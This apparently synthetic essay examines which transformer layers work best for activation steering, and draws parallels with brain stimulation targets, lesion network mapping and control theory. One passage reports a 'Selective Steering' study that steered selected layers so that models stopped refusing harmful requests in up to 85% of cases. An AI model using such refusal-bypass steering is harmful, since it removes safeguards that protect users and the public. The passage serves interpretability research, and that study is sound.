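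Raj's best layers in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, 12 to 16, lie within this range. That is weak support, because the range covers over 40% of the model. OPT would be a better test because it has the same number of layers but its dimension peaks later. If high dimension makes a layer a good place to steer, steering concepts in OPT should work best between layers 17 and 23 rather than near layer 13.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied transformers, state-space models (which replace attention with a running summary of the text) and vision models. One of their measures, prompt entropy, describes how varied the token vectors within a single prompt are. In its simplest form it is

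$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length along the $i$-th of their main directions. Four perpendicular vectors of equal length give $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and four identical vectors give 0. In transformers that predict the next token, prompt entropy dropped in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues call this an information bottleneck.

The two findings are compatible because intrinsic dimension compares different texts, while prompt entropy compares the tokens of one text. In the middle layers, the tokens of a text could all carry its general content, which would make them more alike, while different texts spread out along more directions. A vector for something general, such as cheerfulness, might then work at many tokens. But low entropy can also have a simpler cause, since a single very long token vector is enough to lower it if the vectors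 aren't first scaled to equal length.

Skean and colleagues also found that intermediate layers often gave better representations for other tasks than the last layer. Three of their measures correlated well with performance on those tasks, including curvature, which is how sharply the path through successive tokens' vectors turns. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) found that average curvature in GPT-2 XL was lowest around layer 23 of 48, but Turner and colleagues' "weddings" vector worked best at layer 6 of the same model. Performance on other tasks also mostly reflects what one can read from a layer, which is an unreliable guide to what one can change there.

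Intrinsic dimension, prompt entropy and average curvature each give one curve per model. If any of them determined where steering works, every concept would have the same best layer. To test this, we need measures that can differ between concepts.

### How well the difference vectors agree

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured almost exactly what the idea of a shared form requires. They chose 20 concepts, including humor, hedging, evil, sycophancy, seafaring and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. They wrote a definition of each concept and had another language model, GPT-5, generate five pairs of instructions for and against it, as well as 100 questions. Combining the pairs with the questions gave 500 difference vectors per layer. After scaling each vector to length 1, they computed the average cosine over all pairs of vectors:

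$$A_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat d_i \cdot \hat d_j$$

Alignment is the average pairwise cosine between the difference vectors at a layer. It is high when the shared part $s$ is large compared with the $c_i$. For example, if three difference vectors at some layer are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), their pairwise cosines are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96, so the alignment is 0.79. If the vectors at another layer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), the cosines are 0, −0.60 and 0.80, and the alignment is 0.07. The average of the vectors at that second layer is a poor match for the first of them, with a cosine of 0.22.

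Robertson and colleagues found that layers with high alignment were much more likely to steer well. They measured alignment at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, but steered with the average difference over the response tokens, which worked better. They steered every fifth layer with three coefficients, and a language model rated how strongly each response expressed the concept.

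They then used alignment to speed up the search for good settings in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. An optimizer had 50 trials to find the combination of layer and coefficient with the best score, which was the average of the concept rating and a coherence rating. On average, it took 13.7 trials to reach 95% of its eventual best score when searching all layers, and 8.2 trials, or 39.8% fewer, when searching only the 15 layers with the highest alignment. The restriction changed the best score by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average, but it clearly lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

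Part of the saving may come from having fewer layers to search. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, 15 randomly chosen layers would include the best one 58% of the time. The result for Llama 3.3 70B is more informative, because 15 random layers would include the best of its 80 only 19% of the time. Restricting the search in that model reduced the number of trials by 42.7% and slightly improved the final result.

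Robertson and colleagues also report that the best layer depends strongly on the concept, and that alignment curves vary widely between concepts and models. They therefore criticize the common practice of steering every concept at the same layer. Their findings are the most direct evidence so far against claim (a), that unrelated concepts steer best at neighboring layers. They tested 20 concepts, which are far more diverse than Raj's seven behaviors, and used free text instead of multiple-choice questions.

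Some of the variation in the best layer is probably noise. In a check on Gemma 3 27B, three judges rated the same responses from 39 combinations of layer and coefficient. All three agreed on the best combination for only 9 of the 20 concepts, and for 4 concepts each judge ranked a different combination first. Yet the judges' best scores for each concept were closely correlated, so many combinations must work almost equally well, and small errors can change which one comes first. The alignment curves also differ, but they don't depend on a judge, so this noise can't explain their differences.

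The difference vectors also show how much of a concept is common to different contexts. Robertson and colleagues attributed 42% of the variation in direction to the question, 16% to the wording of the instructions, and 42% to an interaction between the two, averaged over layers, concepts and models. So the direction depended much more on what the text was about than on how the instruction described the concept.

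Concepts with a large question effect in one model usually had a large one in the others, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87. For example, humor and sycophancy varied a lot with the question, while moralizing varied little. How much a concept's direction is shared across questions therefore seems to depend partly on the concept itself. Steering tended to work less well for concepts whose direction rotated more from question to question, with a correlation of −0.46.

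### When disagreement counts in a layer's favor

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same difference vectors but gives higher scores to layers where they are more spread out. It treats each vector as a point and connects the points with the shortest possible network of lines (a minimum spanning tree). The layer's score is the total length of the lines.

The tree has length 0.92 for the three vectors from the first example layer and 2.05 for those from the second. Tree length would therefore select the second layer, whereas Robertson and colleagues' measure would select the first. This conflict is inherent for vectors of length 1, because the squared distance between two of them is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Lower cosines therefore mean longer distances and usually a longer tree.

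Nguyen and colleagues argue that existing methods ignore how far the difference vectors spread. Their main comparison is LayerNavigator, a 2025 method by Sun and colleagues that adds two scores. One measures how well the examples with and without the concept separate along the steering vector, and the other how closely the individual difference vectors follow it. If the variation between examples grows by a factor of $\sigma$ while the averages stay the same, the separation score becomes

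$$D = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W}$$

where $B$ is the variation between the two groups and $W$ is the original variation within them. With $B = W = 1$, doubling the variation lowers $D$ from 0.5 to 0.2 but doubles the length of the tree. This proves that the two criteria can rank layers in opposite orders, but not which order is better for steering.

Nguyen and colleagues steered two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models toward six traits or goals, such as conscientiousness and building alliances. They scored the probability of the matching answer to yes-or-no questions. They tested two versions of the tree, both of which first standardize each entry of the activations. One version keeps the lengths of the difference vectors, while the other scales each vector to length 1.

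The version that ignores length beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 combinations of model and number of steered layers, and tied in one. The version that keeps length won seven, lost seven and tied one. This somewhat weakens the argument, because the spread in length was supposed to be what earlier methods missed.

Most of the gain also comes from one model. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a single layer of Qwen2.5 3B, the average probability was 71.8% with the length-free tree and 64.3% both with LayerNavigator and without steering. In the other four models, the two methods differed by at most 1.4 points in either direction. Randomly chosen layers did almost as well there, within about 3 points of both methods. For Qwen2.5 3B, the random choices all came from the middle third of the model. If that was true of the other models, many middle layers must steer about equally well.

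In Qwen2.5 3B, the length-free tree selected layer 35, the last one, for all six tasks. A vector added there can only shift the balance between the two answers by the same amount for every question, as in Wang and Koehn's experiment.

Such a shift can still raise the score. Suppose a model leans toward "Yes", so that its log-odds for "Yes" are 3 when "Yes" is the matching answer and 1 when "No" is. The matching answer then has a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, which averages 0.61. Lowering the log-odds by 2 in both cases makes both probabilities 0.73. A correction of this kind could produce gains in all six tasks without making the traits easier to control at the last layer.

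### Two classes on opposite sides of zero

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use another criterion. They compute the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, and project both onto a single direction $\hat d$ that represents the difference well across the whole model. They steer only layers where the projections have opposite signs:

$$(\mu^+ \cdot \hat d)\,(\mu^- \cdot \hat d) < 0$$

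Projections of 1 and −1 meet this condition, but 5 and 2 don't, although they are farther apart. The result depends on where zero is, unlike alignment and tree length, which use only differences between activations. The criterion also uses only the two averages, so it doesn't measure whether individual examples agree, which alignment does.

In Qwen2.5 7B, both averages were near zero in early layers, on opposite sides of zero in middle layers, and closer to zero but still on opposite sides in late layers. Dang and Ngo tested the criterion in three smaller or similar-sized models by rotating the stream without changing its length. Steering the selected layers overcame refusal in 68 to 85% of cases, compared with 28 to 55% for steering all layers. Steering only the first half of the layers, or a random half, succeeded in at most 2% of cases, and steering only the second half succeeded in at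 most 24%.

The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they chose the rotation angle that worked best for the selected layers and used it for all the others. Dividing the model in half also splits any effective band in the middle, so each half may contain too little of it. The experiment shows that the choice of layers matters a great deal for refusal, but it doesn't test whether the same layers would work for other behaviors.

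### Whether the predictors agree across concepts

If effective layers share a property that does not depend on the concept, a good predictor should select similar layers for unrelated concepts. Nguyen and colleagues list the layers that each method selected in the 36-layer Qwen2.5 3B. LayerNavigator has two parts, a separation score and a consistency score.

| Criterion | Conscientiousness | Religion | Self-improvement | Self-awareness | Alliances | Impact |
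|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 21 | 22 | 22 | 20 | 23 | 22 |
| Consistency | 26 | 23 | 34 | 25 | 34 | 25 |
| Both (LayerNavigator) | 21 | 22 | 23 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Tree, with length | 23 | 35 | 22 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| Tree, without length | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Two criteria each select nearly the same layer for every task, but separation selects layers 20 to 23 and the length-free tree selects layer 35. If we judged them only by agreement across tasks, both would seem to have found a control point. A predictor can therefore select the same layer for every concept because of what it measures or how the questions are written, even if steering those concepts works better at other layers.

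LayerNavigator chose layers at relative depths of 0.60 to 0.71, very close to Raj's best layers in Qwen2.5 7B. But steering there in the 3B model hardly changed the average score, and for conscientiousness it lowered the probability of the matching answer from 69% to 61%. So the similar depths don't confirm that this band is also a good place to steer in the smaller model.

Consistency is the criterion most like Robertson and colleagues' alignment. If all difference vectors have length 1, the two rank layers in the same order, because the average cosine with the mean vector depends only on the average pairwise cosine and the number of vectors. In the table, consistency selects layers 23 to 26 for four tasks and layer 34 for the other two. This fits their finding that alignment peaks at different depths for different concepts, although all six tasks here use the same yes-or-no format.

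Consistency is not always a useful guide, however. When Nguyen and colleagues used it alone to select one layer in Qwen2.5 32B, the average probability of the matching answer was 83.0%, compared with 83.1% for random layers. The test could not reveal much, because without steering the model already gave the matching answer with an average probability of 82.7%, and above 95% for two of the six tasks.

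Other predictors are also inconclusive. Logit-lens accuracy is better at predicting which concepts can be steered than where to steer them, and attention-based scores have similar profiles for several groups of concepts but not for all. The evidence from alignment fits the idea that a shared form makes a concept easier to steer, but it doesn't support the claim that all concepts take this form at the same layers.

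It is still unclear how much the effective layers differ between concepts, because two alignment curves can peak at different layers but be high across many of the same ones. One could test this with Robertson and colleagues' data by averaging, for each concept, the alignment curves of the other 19 and searching only the 15 layers where this average is highest. If that saved as many trials as using the concept's own curve, the curve's useful information would be about the layers rather than the concept. If it saved far fewer, the best layer to steer would depend mainly on the concept.

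## Brain stimulation targets that work across disorders

Brain researchers have faced a similar question for longer, about regions and disorders rather than layers and concepts. Doctors stimulate a handful of regions to treat conditions as different as Parkinson's disease, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). If stimulating one region really helps in many disorders, that region may have a special position in the brain's network. But the methods researchers use to find targets could also make the targets overlap across disorders, and since January 2026 researchers have been arguing about how much of the overlap comes from those methods.

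### Electrodes, coils and connections

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon implants thin electrodes that deliver electrical pulses to a small region deep in the brain. *Opportunities of connectomic neuromodulation* (Horn and Fox, 2020) reports that over 150,000 patients had benefited from it. DBS improves movement and quality of life in Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and dystonia, which causes involuntary muscle contractions. US regulators have also approved it for epilepsy that resists medication and, under a special exemption, for OCD.

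Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) needs no surgery. A coil on the scalp produces brief magnetic pulses, which induce currents in the cortex below. Pulses at 1 Hz or slower usually make the cortex less excitable, and pulses at 5 Hz or faster usually make it more excitable (To, De Ridder and colleagues, 2018, *Changing Brain Networks Through Non-invasive Neuromodulation*). The effect also depends on the state of the cortex at the time. A related method sends a weak constant current between electrodes on the scalp.

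An experimenter who steers a language model at layer 13 adds a different vector for each concept, while a brain stimulator delivers much the same kind of pulses whatever the disorder. Doctors can choose the site, strength and frequency of the pulses, but they can't impose a chosen pattern of activity on the neurons. A brain target that works for several disorders is therefore more like a single vector that improves several behaviors than like a single layer.

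Researchers increasingly choose stimulation targets by looking at which other regions a site connects to. Structural connectivity is the nerve fibers between regions, which researchers estimate from how water diffuses through the brain. Functional connectivity is the correlation between two regions' activity over time, usually measured while a person rests in a scanner. Averaging such scans over many healthy people, often about 1,000, gives a normative connectome, a standard map of connections that researchers can use for patients they haven't scanned.

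For deep brain stimulation (DBS), researchers first estimate which tissue each patient's electrode activates. They then look up that tissue's connections in the connectome and search for those that are stronger in patients who improved more. Horn and Fox report that in OCD, connectivity identified this way in one half of the patients explained about 30% of the variance in improvement in the other half.

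Functional connectivity is only a correlation, and two regions can be correlated because a third drives both. *Perturbation of resting-state network nodes* (Momi, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2021) reports that stimulation spreads more along structural connections than functional ones. Precise aim doesn't guarantee success either. *Precision in Delivery, Variability in Response* (Rudnik, 2026), a review of TMS, points out that the same coil position can have different biological effects depending on medication, the state of the brain and the orientation of the neurons.

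### Two sites, one network

Fox, Buckner and colleagues (2014), in *Resting-state networks link invasive and noninvasive brain stimulation*, asked why implanted electrodes and scalp devices can help with the same disease although they stimulate different places. For 14 diseases, they listed the sites where each approach seemed to work best and checked whether activity at those sites was correlated at rest. They found a correlation in every disease except epilepsy, according to Pacific Standard's *Mysterious Resting State Networks Might Be What Allow Different Brain Therapies*.

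Sites where stimulation had not worked lacked this connectivity. The sign of the correlation was also related to whether excitatory or inhibitory stimulation from outside the skull had helped. Both results make a coincidence less likely. Two regions that each correlate with much of the brain will probably correlate with each other, whatever diseases are treated by stimulating them, but this alone would not explain why the ineffective sites were different.

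The study found several stimulation sites for each disease, which is different from finding one site that works for several diseases. The equivalent in a language model would be steering joy from either layer 14 or layer 18 because both affect the same later computation. No single site or layer is special if intervening at any other would work too.

Two stimulation sites can partly replace each other in treating OCD. In a trial described by Horn and Fox, Tyagi and colleagues implanted electrodes in the same patients at both the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, and the anterior limb of the internal capsule, a bundle of fibers. Stimulating either site reduced obsessive-compulsive symptoms by similar amounts, but stimulating the subthalamic nucleus did more for rigid thinking, and stimulating the internal capsule did more for depressed mood. The two sites therefore seem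 to share one circuit for the main symptoms and to affect different circuits for the others.

### One region of the cortex for many disorders

The best candidate for a shared TMS target is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. To and colleagues describe it as a hub involved in general cognitive and emotional processing, and they think this is why stimulating it helps in several disorders. Stimulation there also changes activity elsewhere in the brain. In healthy people, for example, a weak constant current over the left side reduced the region's connectivity with the thalamus, which might explain some of the pain relief reported in other experiments.

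The clinical evidence is much stronger for some disorders than for others. European guidelines that Lefaucheur and colleagues published in 2020 rate repeated TMS at this site as definitely effective only for depression, with high-frequency pulses on the left. They rate it as probably effective for fibromyalgia pain and for depression in Parkinson's disease with high-frequency pulses on the left, for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with high-frequency pulses on the right, and for depression with low-frequency pulses on the right. The evidence for every other condition treated there, including schizophrenia, addiction, OCD and tinnitus, was too weak for either rating.

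Depression in Parkinson's disease is hardly a separate case, which leaves depression, fibromyalgia pain and PTSD. These often occur together, and pain and PTSD ratings may improve partly because mood does. Treatment for PTSD also uses the opposite side of the brain, so "the same target" covers one region in each hemisphere and two kinds of pulses.

The same targets may seem to work across disorders partly because of which sites researchers chose to test. A coil can easily reach the prefrontal cortex, and success in depression gave researchers a reason to try it for other disorders. If they had tested ten regions for each disorder, they might have found a better one. Steering research has the same problem, since many researchers steer middle layers because previous studies did.

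The region may also contain more than one useful target. Horn and Fox cite evidence that sadness and similar symptoms respond best when TMS reaches one network, while anxiety and bodily symptoms such as poor sleep respond best when it reaches another. If so, two patients with the same diagnosis may need the coil in slightly different places.

### Four disorders in one small nucleus

The subthalamic nucleus is a better example of a shared target because surgeons have implanted electrodes there to treat several disorders and recorded the results. In *Mapping dysfunctional circuits in the frontal cortex using deep brain stimulation*, Hollunder, Ostrem and colleagues (2024) studied 534 electrodes in patients with dystonia, Tourette's syndrome, Parkinson's disease or OCD. For each disorder, they looked for the connections that the electrodes had activated in the patients who improved most.

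The useful connections led to a different part of the frontal lobe in each disorder. From back to front, these were sensorimotor cortex in dystonia, primary motor cortex in Tourette's syndrome, the supplementary motor area in Parkinson's disease, and the ventromedial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortices in OCD. The best places to stimulate within the nucleus also differed. The apparent single target for four disorders is therefore a place where several circuits pass close to one another.

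A single disorder can involve more than one of these circuits. Horn and Fox report that in Parkinson's disease, slowness and stiffness improved more when the electrode had strong connections to the supplementary motor area, and tremor improved more when it had strong connections to the primary motor cortex. Side effects also depend on small differences in position. An electrode too far to the side can cause muscle contractions and slurred speech, and one placed too low can cause impulsive behavior.

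Electrode placement may exaggerate the separation between disorders. Surgeons generally aim at a more forward and inner part of the nucleus for OCD than for Parkinson's disease, and an analysis can only identify a useful connection if an electrode reached it in at least one patient. Azizi and colleagues' steering scan had the same weakness, since they tested different layers for different tasks. Placement can't explain all of the separation, though, because Hollunder and colleagues also compared patients who had the same disorder but improved by different amounts.

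A common site therefore doesn't imply a common mechanism, and the same is true of layers.

### Lesion network mapping as a sum of rows

Much of the recent interest in common targets comes from studies of patients with brain damage. Lesions that cause the same symptom often lie in different places. Researchers use lesion network mapping (LNM), introduced in 2015, to look for a network that those places share. For example, lesions that cause amnesia lie in many regions, but Horn and Fox report that they all map to a network around the subiculum, next to the hippocampus. Lesions associated with depression map to a network around the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the usual TMS target, so these independent data seemed to confirm that target.

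In this method, researchers first mark where each patient's lesion lies on a standard brain. Then they use the normative connectome to find what that location connects to in healthy people. Finally, they combine the patients' maps, often by keeping the points that connect to at least 75% of the lesions. The patients don't need a functional scan, so researchers can use old case reports.

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that one can write the whole procedure as a single formula:

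$$\text{LNM} = \sum (M \times C)$$

$C$ is the connectome, a table with one row and one column for each brain region. $M$ has one row for each patient, with a 1 in the column of the damaged region and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying $M$ by $C$ picks out the rows of $C$ for the damaged regions, and the sum adds them up. For 50 lesions, this takes less than 10 seconds, compared with 10 to 12 hours for the usual software, and the two methods' maps correlate at 0.96 on average.

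Take a brain with three regions, leaving out each region's correlation with itself:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Region 2 is the hub. Suppose that three patients have disorder X, two with damage to region 1 and one with damage to region 3. Then

$$M \times C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \times C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

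and adding up each column gives the map (0.1, 1.7, 0.2). The table compares it with two other sets of lesions.

| Damaged regions in the three patients | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 3 (disorder X) | 0.1 | **1.7** | 0.2 |
| 1, 3 and 3 (disorder Y) | 0.2 | **1.6** | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 (one lesion in each region) | 0.7 | **1.1** | 0.6 |

The maps for X and Y correlate at 0.99. Both point to region 2, although no patient with either disorder has any damage there. The last row is the sum of all the rows of $C$, which gives each region's degree, or how strongly it correlates with the rest of the brain. Lesions scattered evenly over the brain always produce this map, whatever symptom they cause.

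Real lesion sets approach the same result even with few lesions. In simulations with about 1,000 regions, maps from 10 scattered lesions correlated with degree at more than 0.44. Maps from 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for such studies, correlated with it at more than 0.62.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues then tested published maps. When they moved the lesions to random locations, the new maps correlated with the originals at 0.73 to 0.95 in their main examples, which included epilepsy, addiction and autism. They also left the lesions in place and shuffled the connectome's connections, keeping the number of connections for each region the same. These maps correlated with the originals at 0.66 for neglect (a failure to notice one side of space) and 0.94 for autism. Evidently, neither the lesions' locations nor the detailed wiring had much influence on the maps.

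Of 102 published maps, 78 correlated significantly with degree. The same few regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared in up to 74% of the maps. Several groups have used such maps to propose stimulation targets for addiction, epilepsy and PTSD. According to van den Heuvel and colleagues, many of these targets mainly reflect the connectome's average signal, so doctors should reassess them before giving up sites that have already proved effective.

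The average correlation between published maps was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so two maps share about a fifth of their variance on average. They are more similar than one would expect for unrelated conditions, but far from identical.

Nine basic properties of the connectome, such as degree and the main functional networks, explain 93% of the variance in the maps, but the maps can still differ in how they combine these properties. For example, if one map is nine parts visual network and one part motor network, and another has the opposite proportions, the two networks together explain both maps completely even though the maps are very different. The proportions could therefore still contain information about the disorder.

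### The reply from the method's developers

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard Medical School answered within weeks. Fox helped develop the method and led the 2014 study of the 14 diseases. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), Siddiqi said he and Fox had long known about the overlap and already corrected for it with specificity tests, which van den Heuvel's team had not applied. When they reanalyzed their own data, the results seemed to them specific to each condition.

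A specificity test compares the lesions that cause one symptom with lesions that cause others. For instance, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) uses 716 lesions from 22 other syndromes as the comparison group. In the three-region example, subtracting the map for disorder Y from the map for disorder X gives

$$(0.1,\ 1.7,\ 0.2) - (0.2,\ 1.6,\ 0.1) = (-0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1)$$

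Region 2 no longer stands out, so the test does remove the hub. But the result is just row 1 of $C$ minus row 3, because X has one more lesion in region 1 and Y has one more in region 3. The difference contains information about where the lesions are, which the connectome only converts into another form.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues also argue that the usual test is too easy to pass. It compares a symptom's map with the map from a large group of mixed lesions, which is roughly the degree map, instead of with zero. They simulated sets of 50 lesions that caused no symptoms, and required regions to pass both this test and the usual first one. When the lesions overlapped slightly (0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), 64% of the sets produced a significant region. When overlap was above 0.25, 97% did. A significant result may therefore show only that the lesions cluster somewhere.

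The translated map therefore needs to predict something that the lesions' locations don't, and the evidence that it does is mixed. A 2020 study that Askham cites found that LNM couldn't predict people's deficits after a stroke. Aaron Boes, another of the method's developers, told The Transmitter for *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* that his group often gets better predictions when it adds the maps.

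Fox thinks the most important test of a map is whether it helps patients. At least seven clinical trials rely on lesion network mapping, and Siddiqi's group recently completed trials for anxiety and depression. Earlier attempts to relieve symptoms by stimulating networks identified with this method had mixed results, according to The Transmitter.

A successful trial would show that the target works, but it would not by itself validate the map used to choose it. If LNM tends to return the same hubs for every disorder, it will sometimes pick a good target by accident, as the psychiatrist Sophia Frangou notes. A fairer test would compare the LNM target, the conventional target, and a target derived from randomly placed lesions in similar patients. If all three worked, that would suggest the exact site matters little. If the random lesions led to the same hub as LNM, and stimulating it helped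 in several disorders, that would be evidence for a common target and against the idea that LNM finds targets specific to each disorder.

František Váša of King's College London, who had not used the method, agrees that the maps overlap too much but doesn't think the critics have shown that the maps contain nothing specific to a condition. This middle position fits the figures better than either extreme, since the published maps share a pattern but also differ from one another.

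Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critical paper for the journal, and her colleagues also found that maps for unrelated conditions converge. They think the shared pattern may be interesting in itself, since hubs may really be involved in many disorders. Van den Heuvel and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that LNM can't provide evidence for it. The procedure returns the hubs of any matrix it is given, even a randomized one, so it would find them whether or not they were related to the symptoms.

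### Ten thousand sets of misplaced lesions

In May 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues tried to repair the method in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They object to using the same 75% threshold in every brain region. Suppose that 78% of randomly placed lesions connect to a hub but only 20% connect to a sparsely connected region. The usual threshold would accept an 80% overlap at the hub, though that is close to the chance rate, and reject a 50% overlap at the other region, though that is far above it.

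Their version moves each patient's lesion to a random place, keeping its size and shape and roughly preserving how much the lesions overlap. It does this 10,000 times and computes a map each time. The threshold is so strict that, in practice, a point on the real map counts only if its value is at least as extreme as the values at the same point on all 10,000 random maps.

| Lesions | Number | What remained |
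|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | visual cortex and the visual part of the thalamus |
| Amnesia | 43 | cingulate cortex and hippocampus |
| Stuttering | 20 | putamen |
| Migraine | 11 | nothing |
| Mixed, from ten conditions | 100 | nothing |
| Synthetic | 100 | nothing |

The last two rows are the most important check. The original method finds extensive overlap in mixed and synthetic lesions, but the new one correctly finds none. The surviving regions also make sense, though visual deficits are an easy case because most of the lesions that cause them presumably lie in the visual system. The empty result for migraine could mean that the published map was an artifact or that 11 locations are too few for such a strict test.

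Cui and colleagues also compared related symptoms with each other instead of with hundreds of mixed lesions. Some patients don't realize that they are paralyzed, and others don't realize that they are blind. They found that the two conditions share one region, in a part of the cingulate cortex that processes awareness of one's own body. After they removed the shared pattern, motor regions remained for unawareness of paralysis and visual regions for unawareness of blindness.

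These results seem to contradict those of van den Heuvel and colleagues, who also used null models. They found that 70 of 78 maps were no different from maps of random lesions, and they doubted that a null-model correction could fix the method. The two groups used many of the same lesions, since Cui and colleagues took those for amnesia, stuttering and migraine from van den Heuvel and colleagues' collection. Either amnesia and stuttering are among the few maps that pass both tests, or the outcome depends on details such as whether the random lesions overlap as much as the real ones. Running both tests on all 78 maps would show which explanation is right.

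So far, the repaired method has provided little evidence of targets shared across disorders. The conditions that passed are neurological symptoms with fairly distinct regions. The main results don't include addiction, depression or psychosis, for which researchers had proposed new stimulation sites. If anything, removing the hub pattern makes the maps of different conditions less alike.

### Evidence that does not need the lesion maps

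The dispute affects some of the evidence for common targets much more than the rest.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Does it depend on LNM? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar lesion maps for addiction, psychosis, PTSD and other conditions | sums of rows of one connectome | yes |
| Maps of the best TMS sites within the prefrontal cortex | treatment results combined with a connectome | partly |
| Fox and colleagues on 14 diseases | correlations between pairs of treatment sites | partly |
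| Hollunder and colleagues on the subthalamic nucleus | differences in improvement between patients with implants | hardly |
| The OCD trial with two targets | symptoms of the same patients | no |
| Trials of prefrontal TMS | symptoms with and without real stimulation | no |

Researchers can also run the LNM procedure on stimulation sites instead of lesions, weighting each site by how much the patient improved. The improvement is real, but every site still selects rows from the same matrix. For TMS sites in depression, van den Heuvel and colleagues found that the resulting map correlated at 0.53 with degree and at 0.84 with the connectome's strongest overall pattern. The dispute leaves open exactly where in the prefrontal cortex to put the coil, but it doesn't affect the finding that stimulating this region relieves depression.

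The 2014 study also relies on average resting connectivity, and van den Heuvel and colleagues list it among the framework's applications. However, it tests whether two particular sites correlate, so it doesn't add up rows over many patients. The suitable control would be pairs of sites from different diseases. If the best DBS site for tremor correlated just as well with the best TMS site for depression, we would learn little about either disease from the connection.

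Hollunder and colleagues found four different circuits. A flaw like the one in LNM can't easily explain this, because a procedure that returned the same map for everything would not have told the circuits apart. Their result is also the clearest evidence against a single mechanism behind a shared target.

Treatment results have another advantage over any lesion map because they show the effect of stimulating a site. In *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Hirabayashi (2026) stresses that lesion network mapping can't establish whether a network causes a symptom, or whether doctors should excite or inhibit that network. Hirabayashi proposes testing candidate circuits in animals first.

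Without the lesion maps, the evidence that some targets work across disorders is fairly modest. The evidence for prefrontal TMS is strong for one disorder and weaker for a few others that often accompany it. The subthalamic nucleus is a target for at least four disorders, but through different connections.

The dispute also suggests testing any claim that different inputs lead to the same site by putting random inputs through the same procedure and measuring how well they agree. The random inputs should resemble the real ones in everything except the property in question. If real lesions cluster and random ones don't, for example, the comparison may detect only the clustering. Agreement among disorders is evidence about the brain only to the extent that it exceeds agreement among random lesions. The same test applies to layers, where network control theory gives reason to expect some sites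 to respond strongly to almost any input.

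## What control theory says about layers as control sites

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to use inputs to move a system from one state to another. It provides exact definitions of "easy to control", and neuroscientists have used it for over a decade to rank brain regions as possible stimulation targets. These definitions also apply to layers, once we identify which part of a language model corresponds to a brain region.

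### A network with one hub

In the simplest model, a node's next activity is a weighted sum of its neighbors' current activity, plus any input it receives:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)$$

Here $x$ lists the activity of all nodes and $A$ contains the connection weights. $B$ marks the nodes that receive input, and $u(t)$ is the input at time $t$. The weights have to be small enough for activity to die out when the input stops. The controllability Gramian adds up where the input's effects go over time:

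$$W = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} A^\tau B B^\top (A^\top)^\tau$$

With unlimited time, the least energy (sum of squared inputs) needed to bring the network from rest to state $x$ is $x^\top W^{-1} x$, where $W$ is the Gramian. If $W$ has an eigenvalue of zero, some states are unreachable.

Suppose node 1, the hub, connects to nodes 2 and 3 with a weight of 0.5, and nodes 2 and 3 are not connected to each other. The table shows the energy needed to reach three states of length 1.

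| Target state | Input at node 1 | Input at node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only node 1 active | 0.75 | 3 |
| Nodes 2 and 3 equally active | 1.5 | 6 |
| Only node 3 active | impossible | 13 |

The hub can reach the first two states with little control effort, but it always sends the same signal to nodes 2 and 3, so it can never activate one without the other. Node 2 can reach every state, but it requires more effort.

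Two common measures capture this difference. *The control of brain network dynamics across diverse scales* (2019) describes average controllability as the ease of reaching many nearby states and modal controllability as the ease of reaching distant ones. In practice, researchers compute average controllability as the trace of $W$, which is the total squared activity that a single pulse produces. It is 2 for node 1 and 1.5 for the others. Modal controllability is

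$$\phi_i = \sum_j (1 - \lambda_j^2)\, v_{ij}^2$$

where $\lambda_j$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ and $v_{ij}$ is node $i$'s part in the corresponding pattern of activity. Patterns that fade quickly count for more because they are harder to produce. Node 1 scores 0.5 and the others 0.75.

*Sex differences in network controllability as a predictor of executive function* (2018) explains that the trace of $W$ is only a substitute for the average energy, which depends on the trace of $W^{-1}$. In the example, node 1 has the largest trace, which suggests it needs the least energy, but its average energy is infinite because input to node 1 can't drive the system to every state.

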